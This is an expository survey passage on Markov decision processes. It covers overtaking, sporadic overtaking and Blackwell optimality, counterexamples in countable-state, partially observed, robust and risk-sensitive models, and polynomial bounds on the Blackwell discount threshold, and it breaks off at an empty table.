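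Overtaking optimality is harder to satisfy than bias optimality, but it does not distinguish between bias-optimal stationary policies in a finite MDP. Either all of them are overtaking optimal or none is. Suppose that π* is stationary and overtaking optimal, and that β is any other stationary policy with the highest gain and bias. The lead of π* over β is a repeating pattern plus a part that tends to 0. The pattern averages 0 because the biases are equal. The lead's lower limit is at least 0 because π* is overtaking optimal, so the pattern is never negative and must be 0 throughout. The lead therefore tends to 0, and β is overtaking optimal too.

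### When overtaking optimal policies exist

Denardo and Uriel Rothblum studied the conditions under which overtaking optimal policies exist in 1979. In *Overtaking and Almost-Sure Optimality for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (1996), Leizarowitz derived necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for finite state spaces, and also applied the criterion to individual runs of the process instead of expected rewards.

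The formula for the first $t$ rewards shows that policies that make no mistakes of order −1 or 0 differ in their totals only through $\mathbb{E}[y_0(s_t)]$, the expected bias of the state they have reached. The problem in the alternating example is that this expectation switches between −1/2 and 1/2 forever, because the process is periodic.

A little randomness removes that problem. Suppose that in states 2 and 3 the process now stays where it is with probability 1/4 at each step, and otherwise switches. The lead of taking 2 at time $t$ becomes

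$$\frac23 - c + \frac43\left(-\frac12\right)^t .$$

It still oscillates, but the oscillation dies out. Taking 2 is overtaking optimal if $c \le 2/3$, and taking $c$ is overtaking optimal if $c \ge 2/3$, which agrees with comparing their biases.

Aperiodicity is not enough in general, because competing policies may be ahead at different times. In the borrowing example, an agent who starts in state 1 has a running total equal to the probability that a loan is outstanding. Always borrowing gives totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and waiting one step before starting gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …. An overtaking optimal policy would have to keep up with both, so a loan would have to be outstanding at nearly every late step.

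Suppose instead that the loan continues with probability 1/2 at each step and is otherwise repaid. Always borrowing is then aperiodic, and its total converges to 2/3, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so it is the best stationary policy. But an agent who waits until a loan is unlikely to be outstanding and then borrows has a total close to 1 at that moment. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, at longer and longer intervals, so always borrowing is not overtaking optimal. No other policy is overtaking optimal either, because a high probability of an outstanding loan at one step leaves less chance to take out a new one at the next.

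According to *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (Nowak and Vega-Amaya, 1999), a model from Brown's 1965 work is aperiodic and has no overtaking optimal policy of any kind, although one stationary policy is strongly overtaking optimal among stationary policies. Nowak and Vega-Amaya constructed an aperiodic model in which no stationary policy is strongly overtaking optimal, even among stationary policies. Their model is also geometrically ergodic, meaning that the process approaches its long-run frequencies at an exponential rate, so slow convergence does not explain this.

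In a finite aperiodic model, the total reward of a stationary policy minus $t$ times its gain converges to its bias, so a bias-optimal policy always passes the lower-limit test against other stationary policies. It can still fail the strong version of the test, which requires a policy to be level or ahead at every time from some point on and rules out even a shortfall that dies out. In the alternating example with randomness, neither choice passes the strong test at $c = 2/3$, because the leads are 4/3, −2/3, 1/3, −1/6, … and keep changing sign. Taking 2 is again Blackwell optimal, since the discounted sum of these leads is positive.

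A model avoids both problems if only one action in each state avoids mistakes of orders −1 and 0, and the policy that takes these actions is aperiodic. This policy is then overtaking optimal. A rival policy with a finite total loss must eventually follow it almost all the time, so the rival's expected bias also tends to 0 and it can never recover what it has lost.

### Sporadic overtaking

Another response is to require only that no other policy beats the chosen one. Jonsson notes that studies of optimal growth often use a definition of this kind, under which every policy in the alternating example is optimal for $c$ between 0 and 2. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, examined a version that L. E. Stern introduced in 1984. A policy is sporadic overtaking optimal if, compared with each other policy, its total is at least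 as high at infinitely many horizons.

Flesch and colleagues considered only policies that do not randomize. For deterministic models, they proved that some stationary policy is sporadic overtaking optimal from every state, and that every Blackwell optimal policy has this property. They supposed, for contradiction, that a rival was strictly ahead of a Blackwell optimal policy at all long horizons, and subtracted the gain from every reward. Each loop of the Blackwell optimal policy then totals 0, and each loop of the rival totals either 0 or at most some fixed negative number. If the rival's lead kept shrinking, it would shrink by at least a fixed amount again and again and eventually become negative, so it must stay above some positive number μ. By the identity between leads and discounted values, the rival's advantage in discounted value is then at least about μ when γ is close to 1, which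 contradicts Blackwell optimality.

Flesch and colleagues use the borrowing model to show that the converse is false. In this model, doing nothing is sporadic overtaking optimal because a borrower has to repay at every second step at the latest and is then no longer ahead. But only borrowing is Blackwell optimal. The weaker criterion thus ensures that an optimal policy exists, but it also admits a policy that is not even bias optimal.

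When transitions are random, a sporadic overtaking optimal policy may also not exist. In one counterexample, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or take out a single loan of 1. At each step after that, the loan comes due with probability 1/2, and the agent then repays 1 and receives nothing more. After borrowing, the agent's expected total is the probability that it has not yet repaid, which halves at each step but never reaches 0. Borrowing at any time is therefore better than never borrowing. But borrowing one step later doubles the expected total at every distant horizon, because the loan has had one less step to come due, so no policy is sporadic overtaking optimal.

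The leads in this example all shrink to 0, so by the definition with a lower limit every policy is overtaking optimal. "Sporadic" overtaking is thus weaker only than versions that count every lead, however small. Discounting gives a definite answer: borrowing at once is worth

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)(2+\gamma)}{2-\gamma},$$

which is positive for every γ below 1, and waiting only multiplies it by another factor of γ. Borrowing at once is Blackwell optimal.

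Flesch and colleagues also compared discounted totals over finite horizons at a fixed γ. In deterministic models with γ above the Blackwell threshold, a policy is optimal in this sporadic sense exactly when it is Blackwell optimal. Méder and others had conjectured in a 2012 paper that every MDP has a sporadically optimal policy for every discount factor. Flesch and colleagues proved this for deterministic models and refuted it for random ones. Their counterexample is a variant of the loan, with the repayment chosen so that borrowing has discounted value 0.

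Even in deterministic models, an overtaking optimal policy is not guaranteed to exist if the agent can randomize. Suppose the agent can take out one loan of 1 and must repay it at the next step. Without randomization, every policy eventually has a total of 0. An agent who waits with probability $p$ at each step, and otherwise borrows, always has some chance of holding an unpaid loan, so its expected total is always slightly positive. A higher $p$ gives a higher expected total at all sufficiently long horizons. Since there is no highest $p$ below 1, none of these policies is best.

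## Since the 1960s: General environments, where the criteria can fail

Blackwell's theorem relies on three properties of finite MDPs. First, they have only finitely many stationary policies. Second, the discounted value of each policy is a rational function of γ, so which of two policies has the higher value can change only finitely many times as γ varies. Third, the expected rewards of a stationary policy are a periodic sequence plus a remainder with a finite sum, so discounting and averaging over time rank policies the same way.

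A queue or inventory with no upper limit has infinitely many states, and any of these properties can then fail. Three small models show what happens when they do.

### Infinitely many times to stop

Suppose an agent can stop at any time $k = 1, 2, \dots$ for a single reward of $1 - 2^{-k}$, and gets no reward for waiting. The reward depends on $k$, so the state has to record the time. There are infinitely many states, but only two actions in each.

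Stopping at time $k$ has the discounted value $\gamma^k(1 - 2^{-k})$. Waiting one more step halves the amount by which the reward falls short of 1, but multiplies the whole reward by γ. It is worth at least as much as stopping at $k$ when

$$\gamma\,(1 - 2^{-(k+1)}) \ge 1 - 2^{-k}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad 2^{k+1} - 1 \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The best time to stop therefore grows with the logarithm of $1/(1-\gamma)$:

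| Discount factor | Best $k$ | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.638 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.927 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 0.989 |

No policy is Blackwell optimal. For any two stopping times, there is a last discount factor at which their ranking changes. Stopping at 2 overtakes stopping at 1 at γ = 2/3, stopping at 3 overtakes stopping at 2 at 6/7, and the next changes come at 14/15 and 30/31. These discount factors approach 1, so no discount factor below 1 lies above all the changes.

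Bias optimality fails too. In the limit as γ goes to 1, stopping at $k$ earns $2^{-(k+1)}$ less than stopping at $k+1$. Choosing the time at random does not help, because the expected reward is still below 1 and some fixed stopping time does better. Every policy has gain 0, so all of them are optimal at order −1 and none at order 0.

The agent can still come as close to the best value as it likes. For all γ close enough to 1, stopping at time 10 gives a value within 0.001 of the best. But the agent cannot take the limit of the optimal policies, because waiting is optimal in each state once γ is large enough, and an agent who waits in every state never receives anything.

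### A ranking that never settles

In the second model, the agent makes only one decision, at time 0. It chooses between a stream of zero rewards and a stream whose rewards are 1 at times 0 to 9, −1 at times 10 to 99, 1 at times 100 to 999, and so on. The process then moves along a chain of states, one for each time, and the agent cannot influence it.

This model has just two stationary policies, so the list of candidates is finite. The value of the second stream is

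$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma^{10} + 2\gamma^{100} - 2\gamma^{1000} + \cdots}{1-\gamma},$$

which is not a rational function. Its sign keeps changing:

| Discount factor | Value of the changing stream |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | −7.7 |
| 0.999 | 94 |
| 0.9999 | −919 |

To see that this never stops, write $\gamma = e^{-x}$ and let $f(x)$ be the numerator. Shifting the series by one term gives

$$f(x/10) = -f(x) + 2\,(1 - e^{-x}).$$

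Dividing $x$ by ten therefore reverses the sign, apart from a correction that vanishes as $x$ goes to 0. For $x = 10^{-n}$, the numerator alternates between about 0.092 and −0.092.

Neither stream is Blackwell optimal, and neither is $n$-discount optimal for any $n$. Even at order −1, where the difference is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, each stream repeatedly falls behind the other by about 0.09. The running average of the rewards also keeps swinging between about 0.82 and −0.82. Unlike in the stopping problem, no approximation helps here.

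In the one-state MDP with a similar switching stream, always taking the action with reward 1 was better, but no such action is available here. Jonsson notes that any explicit criterion that treats all times alike will leave some pairs of streams unranked.

### A difference between two orders

In the third model the agent chooses between a stream of zeros and a series of short loans. The loans pay 1 at times 2, 4, 8, 16, … and cost 1 at the following step, so an agent who takes them has a running total of 1 at those times and 0 at all others.

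By the overtaking criterion, the loans are strictly better. Their total never falls below that of the zeros, whereas the zeros fall behind by 1 infinitely often. But by average overtaking the two streams tie, because the average lead over the first $T$ steps is only about $(\log_2 T)/T$. They tie on bias optimality as well, since the difference in discounted value is

$$(1-\gamma)\,(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^8 + \gamma^{16} + \cdots),$$

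and this goes to 0. The sum in brackets roughly counts the powers of two below $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it grows like $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$.

| Discount factor | Difference in value | Difference divided by $1-\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.212 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0532 | 5.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.00863 | 8.6 |

In a finite MDP, the discounted values of two stationary policies with equal gain and bias differ by at most a constant times $1-\gamma$, and the constant is the difference in $y_1$. Here the last column grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The difference vanishes at order 0 but is infinite at order 1, so the loans have no finite coefficient $y_1$ and no Laurent expansion. Blackwell's own definition still applies, because the loans are better at every positive discount factor.

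The overtaking criterion thus separates two bias-optimal stationary policies here, which it never does in a finite MDP.

### When Abel and Cesàro averages disagree

If neither the Abel nor the Cesàro averages of a bounded sequence converge, their ranges of oscillation may share both endpoints, one endpoint or neither. Older examples covered only the case where both endpoints differ. Bishop and colleagues constructed sequences for the remaining cases.

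For an example where the two kinds of average have the same lower limit and the same upper limit, they used alternating blocks of 0s and 1s with lengths 1!, 2!, 3!, and so on. Each block is much longer than everything before it, so both averages come arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often.

Their other sequence is the earlier one with zeros from time $k!$ up to time $2k!$, whose low points are 1/2 for the Cesàro averages but 3/4 for the Abel averages. The reason is a short calculation. The block of zeros has the total discount weight

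$$\gamma^{k!} - \gamma^{2k!} = x - x^2, \qquad x = \gamma^{k!},$$

which is at most 1/4, whatever the discount factor. The other blocks of zeros have almost no weight when $x$ is near 1/2, because they are either much earlier or much later. A Cesàro average can stop exactly at the end of the block, where half of all the terms so far are 0. Discounting has no such sharp cut-off.

Bishop and colleagues turned this sequence into an MDP with states 0, 1, 2, …, in which the only action moves the process from state $x$ to state $x+1$ and the terms of the sequence are costs. There is therefore only one policy, and it is stationary. Its average cost is 1 if defined as an upper limit and 1/2 if defined as a lower limit. Discounted costs approximate the first value but never come near the second. Whether discounting works here therefore depends on a choice of definition that makes no difference to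 the best average in a model with finitely many states.

The same sequence breaks Lippman's equivalence between bias optimality and average overtaking. Suppose an agent chooses between two reward streams, and the first leads in total reward by 0.3 at most times but trails by 0.7 during the blocks from $k!$ to $2k!$. Bounded rewards can produce these leads, since the first stream receives 0.3 at the start, loses 1 when each block begins and regains it when the block ends. The difference in discounted value is an Abel average of the leads, so its lower limit is $0.75 - 0.7 = 0.05$. The first stream is therefore better for every γ close enough to 1, which makes it Blackwell optimal. But the ordinary average of the leads repeatedly falls to about $0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2$, so the first stream is not average overtaking optimal. Neither is the second, which trails by about 0.3 on average before each new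 block.

The disagreement can also affect the best achievable values. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a model by Lehrer and Sorin with countably many states, finitely many actions and deterministic transitions, in which discounting, long finite horizons and the long-run average give three different values. The same happens in a simple model where the agent chooses a number $k$, waits $k$ steps without reward, collects 1 per step for the next $k$ steps, and then receives nothing.

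Over $T$ steps, the best policy waits for half of them and earns an average of 1/2 per step. Yet every policy has gain 0, because its rewards eventually end. Under discounting, waiting $k$ steps gives a normalized value (the value multiplied by $1-\gamma$) of $\gamma^k - \gamma^{2k}$. As $\gamma$ goes to 1, the maximum of this over $k$ approaches 1/4, but the normalized value of any fixed policy goes to 0. So no policy is even approximately optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

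### Conditions that restore the theory

In the stopping problem, trouble arises because the agent can put off the end of the process indefinitely. Hordijk and Sladký excluded this in 1975 by requiring the process to return to a particular state, 0, quickly enough under every stationary policy.

To make "quickly enough" precise, let $y_0(i)$ be a number that is at least 1 and at least as large as any reward in state $i$. Suppose an agent who starts in $i$ collects $y_0$ at every step until the process reaches state 0. The highest expected total over all stationary policies, $y_1(i)$, must be finite. If the agent collects $y_1$ at every step instead, the highest expected total, $y_2(i)$, must also be finite, and so on. Each further order of the Laurent expansion needs a further bound. These $y$'s are bounds, not the coefficients of the expansion. The decision sets must also be compact, and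 rewards, transitions and the products of the transitions with these bounds must change continuously with the decision.

In a finite MDP, the condition on the bounds requires only that every stationary policy can reach state 0 from every state. In a typical queue, where costs grow in proportion to the number of customers, $y_1$ grows with the square of that number, because a queue twice as long takes about twice as long to clear and costs about twice as much per step. The next bound grows with the cube, and so on. All these bounds are finite, so the theory covers many queues and inventories even though their costs are unbounded.

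A small change brings the stopping problem under this condition. Suppose that at each step of waiting, the process ends without a reward with probability 1/10. If the end state is state 0, an agent takes at most ten steps on average to reach it, so the bounds in the waiting states can be 1, 10, 100 and so on. The value of planning to stop at time $k$ is now

$$(0.9\gamma)^k\,(1 - 2^{-k}).$$

The factor $0.9\gamma$ stays below 0.9 however patient the agent is. By the earlier calculation, stopping at 3 is best whenever this factor is between 6/7 and 14/15. Stopping at 3 is therefore optimal for every γ from 20/21 upwards, so a Blackwell optimal policy exists again.

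Hordijk and Sladký used their condition to derive the Laurent expansion up to any chosen order, with a remainder that vanishes uniformly over all policies. They showed that for every $n$ there is a stationary $n$-discount optimal policy. Their proof uses the nested optimality equations and relies on compactness, instead of finiteness, to ensure that some decision rule attains each maximum.

They obtained the complete power series only with bounded rewards and under a stronger assumption, the Doeblin condition. It requires a finite set of states that the process occupies after some fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability, whatever the starting state. A queue that serves one customer at a time fails this condition, because a very long queue cannot become short in a fixed number of steps. *Countable state Markovian decision processes under the Doeblin conditions* imposes the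 condition on every stationary policy, and cites Cyrus Derman as showing that without any conditions even an average-optimal policy may not exist.

Both conditions concern how the process recurs. Rommert Dekker and Arie Hordijk wanted a theory that assumes no special chain structure and so also covers the multichain case. In 1988, in *Average, Sensitive and Blackwell Optimal Policies in Denumerable Markov Decision Chains*, they gave conditions for average optimality that every finite MDP satisfies. These conditions also guarantee that the $n$-discount optimality equations have solutions for every $n$. Their model has countably many states, compact action sets and possibly unbounded rewards, and its rewards and transition probabilities depend continuously on the action.

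In *Blackwell optimality in the class of stationary policies in Markov decision chains*, Hordijk and Yushkevich (1999) extended the method to general state spaces, where a state can be, for instance, an amount of cash. They proved that some deterministic stationary policy is Blackwell optimal among all stationary policies, including randomized ones, and that a lexicographic form of policy improvement leads to such policies. Such a policy is then also Blackwell optimal against policies that use the whole history.

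### What "close to one" means with infinitely many actions

When there are infinitely many policies, Blackwell optimality can mean either that a policy is at least as good as all others on one interval of discount factors, or that it is at least as good as each rival on an interval that may depend on the rival. If there are only finitely many stationary policies, the shortest of these intervals works for all of them, but with infinitely many there may be no shortest interval.

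Suppose an agent chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1 once. It receives $a(1-a)$ immediately, and with probability $a$ it has to pay 1 at the next step. The model has three states, a compact set of actions and continuous rewards and probabilities, and it ends within two steps. The value of choosing $a$ is

$$a(1-a) - \gamma a = a(1-\gamma) - a^2.$$

Choosing 0 has value 0 and beats any fixed positive $a$ once $1-\gamma$ is smaller than $a$. It is therefore Blackwell optimal and $n$-discount optimal for every $n$ when compared with one rival at a time. But at each discount factor below 1, the best choice is $a = (1-\gamma)/2$, which has the positive value $(1-\gamma)^2/4$, so choosing 0 is never the best policy.

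Two descriptions of Veinott's criteria that are equivalent in finite MDPs are also no longer equivalent in this example. The choice of 0 passes his test at every order, because the test compares it with fixed policies. But its shortfall from the highest value is of order $(1-\gamma)^2$, so the shortfall divided by $(1-\gamma)^n$ does not go to 0 when $n$ is 2 or more. The example satisfies Hordijk and Sladký's conditions of compactness, continuity and a quick return to one state, so these conditions can guarantee only the weaker kind of Blackwell optimality.

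For many applications it is enough that the optimal actions converge. Feinberg and Lewis (2018), in *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes*, gave conditions under which discount-optimal actions converge to average-optimal ones as γ goes to 1, with unbounded costs and action sets that need not be compact. They applied this to an inventory with a fixed cost for each order, where the standard rule is to order only when the stock falls below a level $s$ and then refill it to a level $S$. For every large enough discount factor, some rule of this form is optimal, though this may not hold at small discount factors. As γ goes to 1, the two levels have limits that are optimal for average cost.

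This guarantee applies only to the average reward. In the stopping problem, the optimal actions converge to waiting in every state, which has the highest average reward, 0, but the lowest total reward.

### Agents that cannot see the state

Even a finite process can lead to a model with infinitely many states. An agent that does not observe the state directly must base its decisions on its belief, which is the probability of each state given past signals and actions. The usual method treats this belief as the state of a new MDP. With finitely many actions and signals, there are countably many possible beliefs.

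In the two-state counterexample of Rosenberg and colleagues, a machine starts out not ready. At each step the agent can prepare it or run it. Preparing earns nothing and makes an unready machine ready with probability 1/2. Once ready, the machine stays ready. Running earns 1 if the machine is ready and 0 otherwise. The agent never learns its earnings or whether the machine is ready.

After $m$ preparations, the machine is ready with probability $1 - 2^{-m}$. Running it leaves this probability unchanged, so if running is optimal once, it remains optimal for ever. At a fixed discount factor, the best plan is therefore to prepare $m$ times and then always run. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, its value is

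$$\gamma^m\,(1 - 2^{-m}),$$

the same formula as in the stopping problem. The best number of preparations is again 3, 6 and 9 at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and no policy is Blackwell optimal.

The loss is more serious than in the stopping problem because it continues for ever. An agent who stops preparing after $m$ steps has an average reward of $1 - 2^{-m}$. To reach an average of 1, the agent must prepare infinitely often but at a vanishing fraction of steps, for example at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This schedule has the highest gain, but it is not bias optimal. Compared with a machine that is ready from the start, it loses a total of about $1.5\log_2\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, whereas the best plan for each $\gamma$ loses about $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, so the difference grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

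Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved that in every finite MDP with partial observation and for every ε > 0, some policy has a value per step within ε of the best for all γ close enough to 1. The same policy is within ε of the best average over every sufficiently long finite horizon. A loss of ε per step can total $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so this is an approximate form of average optimality, which is much weaker than near optimality in Blackwell's sense.

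Their proof uses a property of beliefs that other countable models lack. For any fixed policy, the average rewards from two starting beliefs differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each state. Nearby beliefs are therefore almost interchangeable, and finitely many of them represent all the others to any desired accuracy. Lehrer and Sorin's model has no such closeness between states, and the theorem fails there.

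If the agent receives no signals, a policy that picks a single action for each belief is enough. In the general case, the policy they constructed randomizes and depends on more than the current belief. In 2002 they left open whether simpler policies are enough, and whether a single policy can be ε-optimal for every ε > 0. In the machine example, the schedule of ever rarer preparations is such a policy.

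### Robust models

Blackwell's theorem can also fail when the states and actions are finite and the agent fully observes the state, if the objective is not an ordinary expected sum. A robust MDP models an agent who does not know the transition probabilities exactly. It specifies a set of possible probabilities, and the agent maximizes the worst-case value over that set.

In an sa-rectangular model, the opponent chooses transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular model, it makes one choice per state, which fixes the probabilities for all actions there. The agent can then gain by randomizing, because the opponent cannot adapt to the action the agent draws.

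Julien Grand-Clément, Marek Petrik and Nicolas Vieille studied robust Markov decision processes without discounting in *Beyond Discounted Returns* (*Operations Research*, 2026). In sa-rectangular models, there is always an average-optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. In s-rectangular models, an average-optimal policy may not exist, and if one does, it may have to depend on the history. They studied Blackwell optimality only in the sa-rectangular case, where approximately Blackwell optimal policies always exist but exactly Blackwell optimal ones may not.

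An exact optimum can be missing even when there are finitely many states and actions, because the opponent may have infinitely many choices that matter. Suppose an agent has two actions, and each can lead to any of three states. The first gives a reward of 1 and then the process ends. The second gives a reward of −1 and then a reward of 1 one step later, so it is worth $-(1-\gamma)$. The third ends the process with no reward. The opponent picks a number $a$, and the agent reaches the first state with probability $a^2$ and the second with probability $a$. The opponent can pick $a$ from 0, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, … for action 1, and from 0, 1/2, 1/8, 1/32, … for action 2. It can also mix these choices, which makes both sets of probabilities convex and closed but never lowers the agent's minimum value.

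The worst-case value of an action is

$$\gamma\,\min_a\,\big[a^2 - a(1-\gamma)\big],$$

and the opponent would like to pick $a = (1-\gamma)/2$. At γ = 1/2 this is 1/4, which is available only against action 1, so the agent should take action 2. At γ = 3/4 it is 1/8, which is available only against action 2, so action 1 is better. Each further halving of $1-\gamma$ reverses the order again, and neither action is optimal for all γ close to 1. At these points the two worst cases are $-\gamma(1-\gamma)^2/4$ and $-3\gamma(1-\gamma)^2/16$, so a wrong choice costs very little. That is why approximate optimality survives.

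This failure requires a set of probabilities with infinitely many corners. If the set for each action is a polyhedron, the opponent needs to consider only its finitely many corners, and the argument with rational functions works again. In 2023, Grand-Clément and Petrik left the questions of non-polyhedral and s-rectangular sets open. The later paper gives a sufficient condition for exact Blackwell optimality in sa-rectangular models that, according to its abstract, covers "virtually any examples from the literature". The failure therefore seems mathematically possible but unlikely in practice. For applications, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille recommend sa-rectangular sets that contain all probabilities within a certain distance of an estimate.

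### Risk-sensitive agents

A risk-sensitive agent cares about the spread of its total reward $Z$ as well as its mean. The common choice is to maximize the entropic utility

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Z}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[Z] + \frac{\theta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(Z),$$

where θ is negative for an agent who dislikes risk, and the approximation holds for small θ. As θ goes to 0, the formula becomes the ordinary expectation.

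Under discounting, all rewards from time $n$ on carry an extra factor $\gamma^n$. This factor does not affect decisions based on expected reward, but in the entropic utility it turns θ into $\theta\gamma^n$. The agent therefore acts as if it were becoming less sensitive to risk, and the best discounted policy usually changes over time. Blackwell's proof starts from a stationary optimal policy for each discount factor, so it does not apply here.

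Suppose, for example, that at each step an agent can take a safe reward of 0.4 or toss a coin for 0 or 1, and that θ = −2. At full sensitivity, the coin is worth only about 0.28, compared with 0.5 without risk aversion, so the agent takes the safe reward. It switches to the coin when $\theta\gamma^n$ has shrunk to about −0.82. This happens after 9 steps at γ = 0.9, after 89 at γ = 0.99 and after 889 at γ = 0.999. No policy is optimal at all three discount factors, and the switch keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

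Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. The optimal discounted policy can use a different rule at each step. For each $n$, there is a discount factor above which using the rule for step $n$ forever is optimal for the risk-sensitive average, which is the long-run entropic utility per step. In the example, the safe reward is the better choice for the average. The rule for step 10 chooses it when γ is above about 0.915, and the rule for step 100 chooses it when γ is above about 0.991. The bound rises towards 1 as $n$ grows, so no single discount factor works for all steps.

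The conclusion also concerns only average optimality, and the theorem needs stronger assumptions about the process. Bäuerle and colleagues assume that the next-step distributions from any two states overlap, whatever the actions, and that after some number of steps the set of possible states is the same from every starting state. A single recurrent class is enough for the ordinary average but may not be when the agent is sensitive to risk. Their proof replaces rational functions with a contraction argument, in which each step of the optimality equation brings different value functions closer together, up to a constant.

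For every fixed discount factor γ and every θ, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step from a certain time on, because $\theta\gamma^n$ goes to 0. The original proof had steps that were hard to verify, and Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) gave a new one in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*. If θ is close enough to 0, with γ fixed, a policy that is stationary from the start is optimal.

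Pitera and Stettner warn that this final rule can be entirely different from the Blackwell optimal policy. The final rule describes how an agent acts once its sensitivity to risk has almost disappeared, while the average criterion keeps θ fixed. In the example, the final rule at every discount factor is to toss the coin, which is the wrong choice under the risk-sensitive average criterion. Letting γ go to 1 at a fixed step and letting the step go to infinity at a fixed γ therefore lead to opposite choices.

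## 2009–2026: How close to one the discount factor must be

Blackwell's theorem suggests a simple method for finite MDPs: choose a discount factor very close to 1, solve the discounted problem with standard software and keep the resulting policy. This works if the discount factor is high enough, but Blackwell's proof doesn't show how to calculate the required value from the rewards and transition probabilities. Explicit bounds appeared almost fifty years later.

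### A tie above the last switch

Every Blackwell optimal policy has a smallest discount factor from which it stays optimal all the way to 1. All Blackwell optimal policies share this number, because their values agree at every discount factor. A policy can be optimal at a discount factor above this number without being Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik pointed this out in 2023 and noted that several papers, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, had suggested otherwise.

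Suppose an agent can go straight to an end state with reward 0, or first collect the rewards −9, 42, −64 and 32. The second option is worth

$$-9 + 42\gamma - 64\gamma^2 + 32\gamma^3 = (2\gamma - 1)(4\gamma - 3)^2 .$$

This is positive for every γ between 1/2 and 1 except 3/4, where it is 0. So collecting the rewards is the only Blackwell optimal policy, and it is optimal from 1/2 onwards. But the two options tie at γ = 3/4, so an algorithm may return the one that is not Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik's own example also uses the values 1/2 and 3/4.

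They therefore defined what is now usually called the Blackwell threshold, $\gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}}$. It is the smallest number such that, for every γ strictly between it and 1, every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In the example it is 3/4.

The error they corrected is small. Above 1/2, the wrong policy is optimal at a single point, and any finite MDP has only finitely many such points, so a γ picked at random would almost surely miss them. An approximate algorithm is more likely to choose the wrong policy, because the two policies are almost equally good near a tie. At γ = 0.76, their values differ by less than 0.001.

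Gaubert and colleagues defined a threshold $\gamma_n$ for each of Veinott's criteria in the same way: above it, every discount-optimal policy is $n$-discount optimal. The criteria become stricter as $n$ grows, so

$$\gamma_{-1} \le \gamma_0 \le \gamma_1 \le \cdots \le \gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}} .$$

In the four-choice example, $\gamma_{-1}$ is 0 because every choice has the highest gain, and all the other thresholds are 0.9.

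### Three numbers that describe the model

A bound on the threshold cannot depend on the number of states alone, as changing one reward in the four-choice example showed. Grand-Clément and Petrik illustrate this with a two-state model that can be read as a simple investment. The agent can do nothing, or pay $W$ once for an income of 1 per step, starting one step later and continuing forever. The income is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 1/\rho$, so buying is worthwhile when the interest rate $\rho$ is below $1/W$. Raising $W$ moves every threshold towards 1, even the one of order −1, because an agent who never buys has gain 0 instead of 1.

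The recent bounds use three numbers:

- $N$ is the number of states.
- $W$ is the largest absolute value of any reward, after scaling the rewards to integers.
- $M$ is a common denominator of all the transition probabilities.

Howard's taxicab problem has $N = 3$ and $M = 16$, and multiplying its rewards by 4 gives $W = 64$. A model without random transitions has $M = 1$.

The bounds are easiest to state in terms of the interest rate at the threshold, $\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}} = (1-\gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}})/\gamma_{\mathrm{Bw}}$. A large $1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ means the discount factor must be very close to 1.

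### Why an integer polynomial has no tiny roots

In the investment example, the advantage of buying is $1/\rho - W$. Multiplying by $\rho$ gives $1 - W\rho$, a polynomial with integer coefficients whose root is the threshold. Such a polynomial exists for every finite MDP with rational data, and its roots cannot lie arbitrarily close to 0.

The simplest result of this kind is Cauchy's bound. If no coefficient of an integer polynomial exceeds $H$ in size, every positive root is at least $1/(2H)$. To see why, divide by a power of the variable $x$ so that the constant term is not 0. As a non-zero integer, it is at least 1 in size. For $0 < x < 1/(2H)$, the other terms add up to at most

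$$H(x + x^2 + x^3 + \cdots) = \frac{Hx}{1-x} < 2Hx < 1,$$

so they cannot cancel it. A bound on the coefficients is therefore also a bound on the threshold, and most of the progress since 2008 has come from finding polynomials with smaller coefficients.

Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, used this method to calculate an explicit discount factor. Miltersen and Daniel Andersson published a version in 2009, which Allamigeon and colleagues regard as the first bound of its kind. The calculation writes the values of two policies as fractions by Cramer's rule and multiplies out the denominators, which leaves a polynomial in $1-\gamma$. To make every coefficient an integer, it multiplies each row of the linear system by all the denominators in that row. This makes the coefficients larger than necessary, and they can reach $2(N!)^2\,4^N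 M^{2N^2}$, where $M$ also bounds the rewards. The bound was enough for Gurvich and Miltersen to reduce average-reward games to discounted games, because they only needed a discount factor they could write with a reasonable number of digits.

Grand-Clément and Petrik worked with polynomials in γ that have roots at 1 and at the discount factor where two policies tie. They applied a bound that Rump proved in 1979 on the distance between any two roots of a polynomial. That generality weakens the result, because Rump's bound raises the size of the coefficients to the power $2N-1$. Gaubert and colleagues noted in 2025 that only a root's distance to 1 matters. Using a bound by Lagrange and better estimates of the coefficients, they reduced the number of digits in $1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ from the order of $N^2$ to the order of $N$.

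For ten states, probabilities in halves and rewards of at most 1 in size, the successive bounds are:

| Year | Upper bound on $1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ for $N=10$, $M=2$, $W=1$ |
|---|---|
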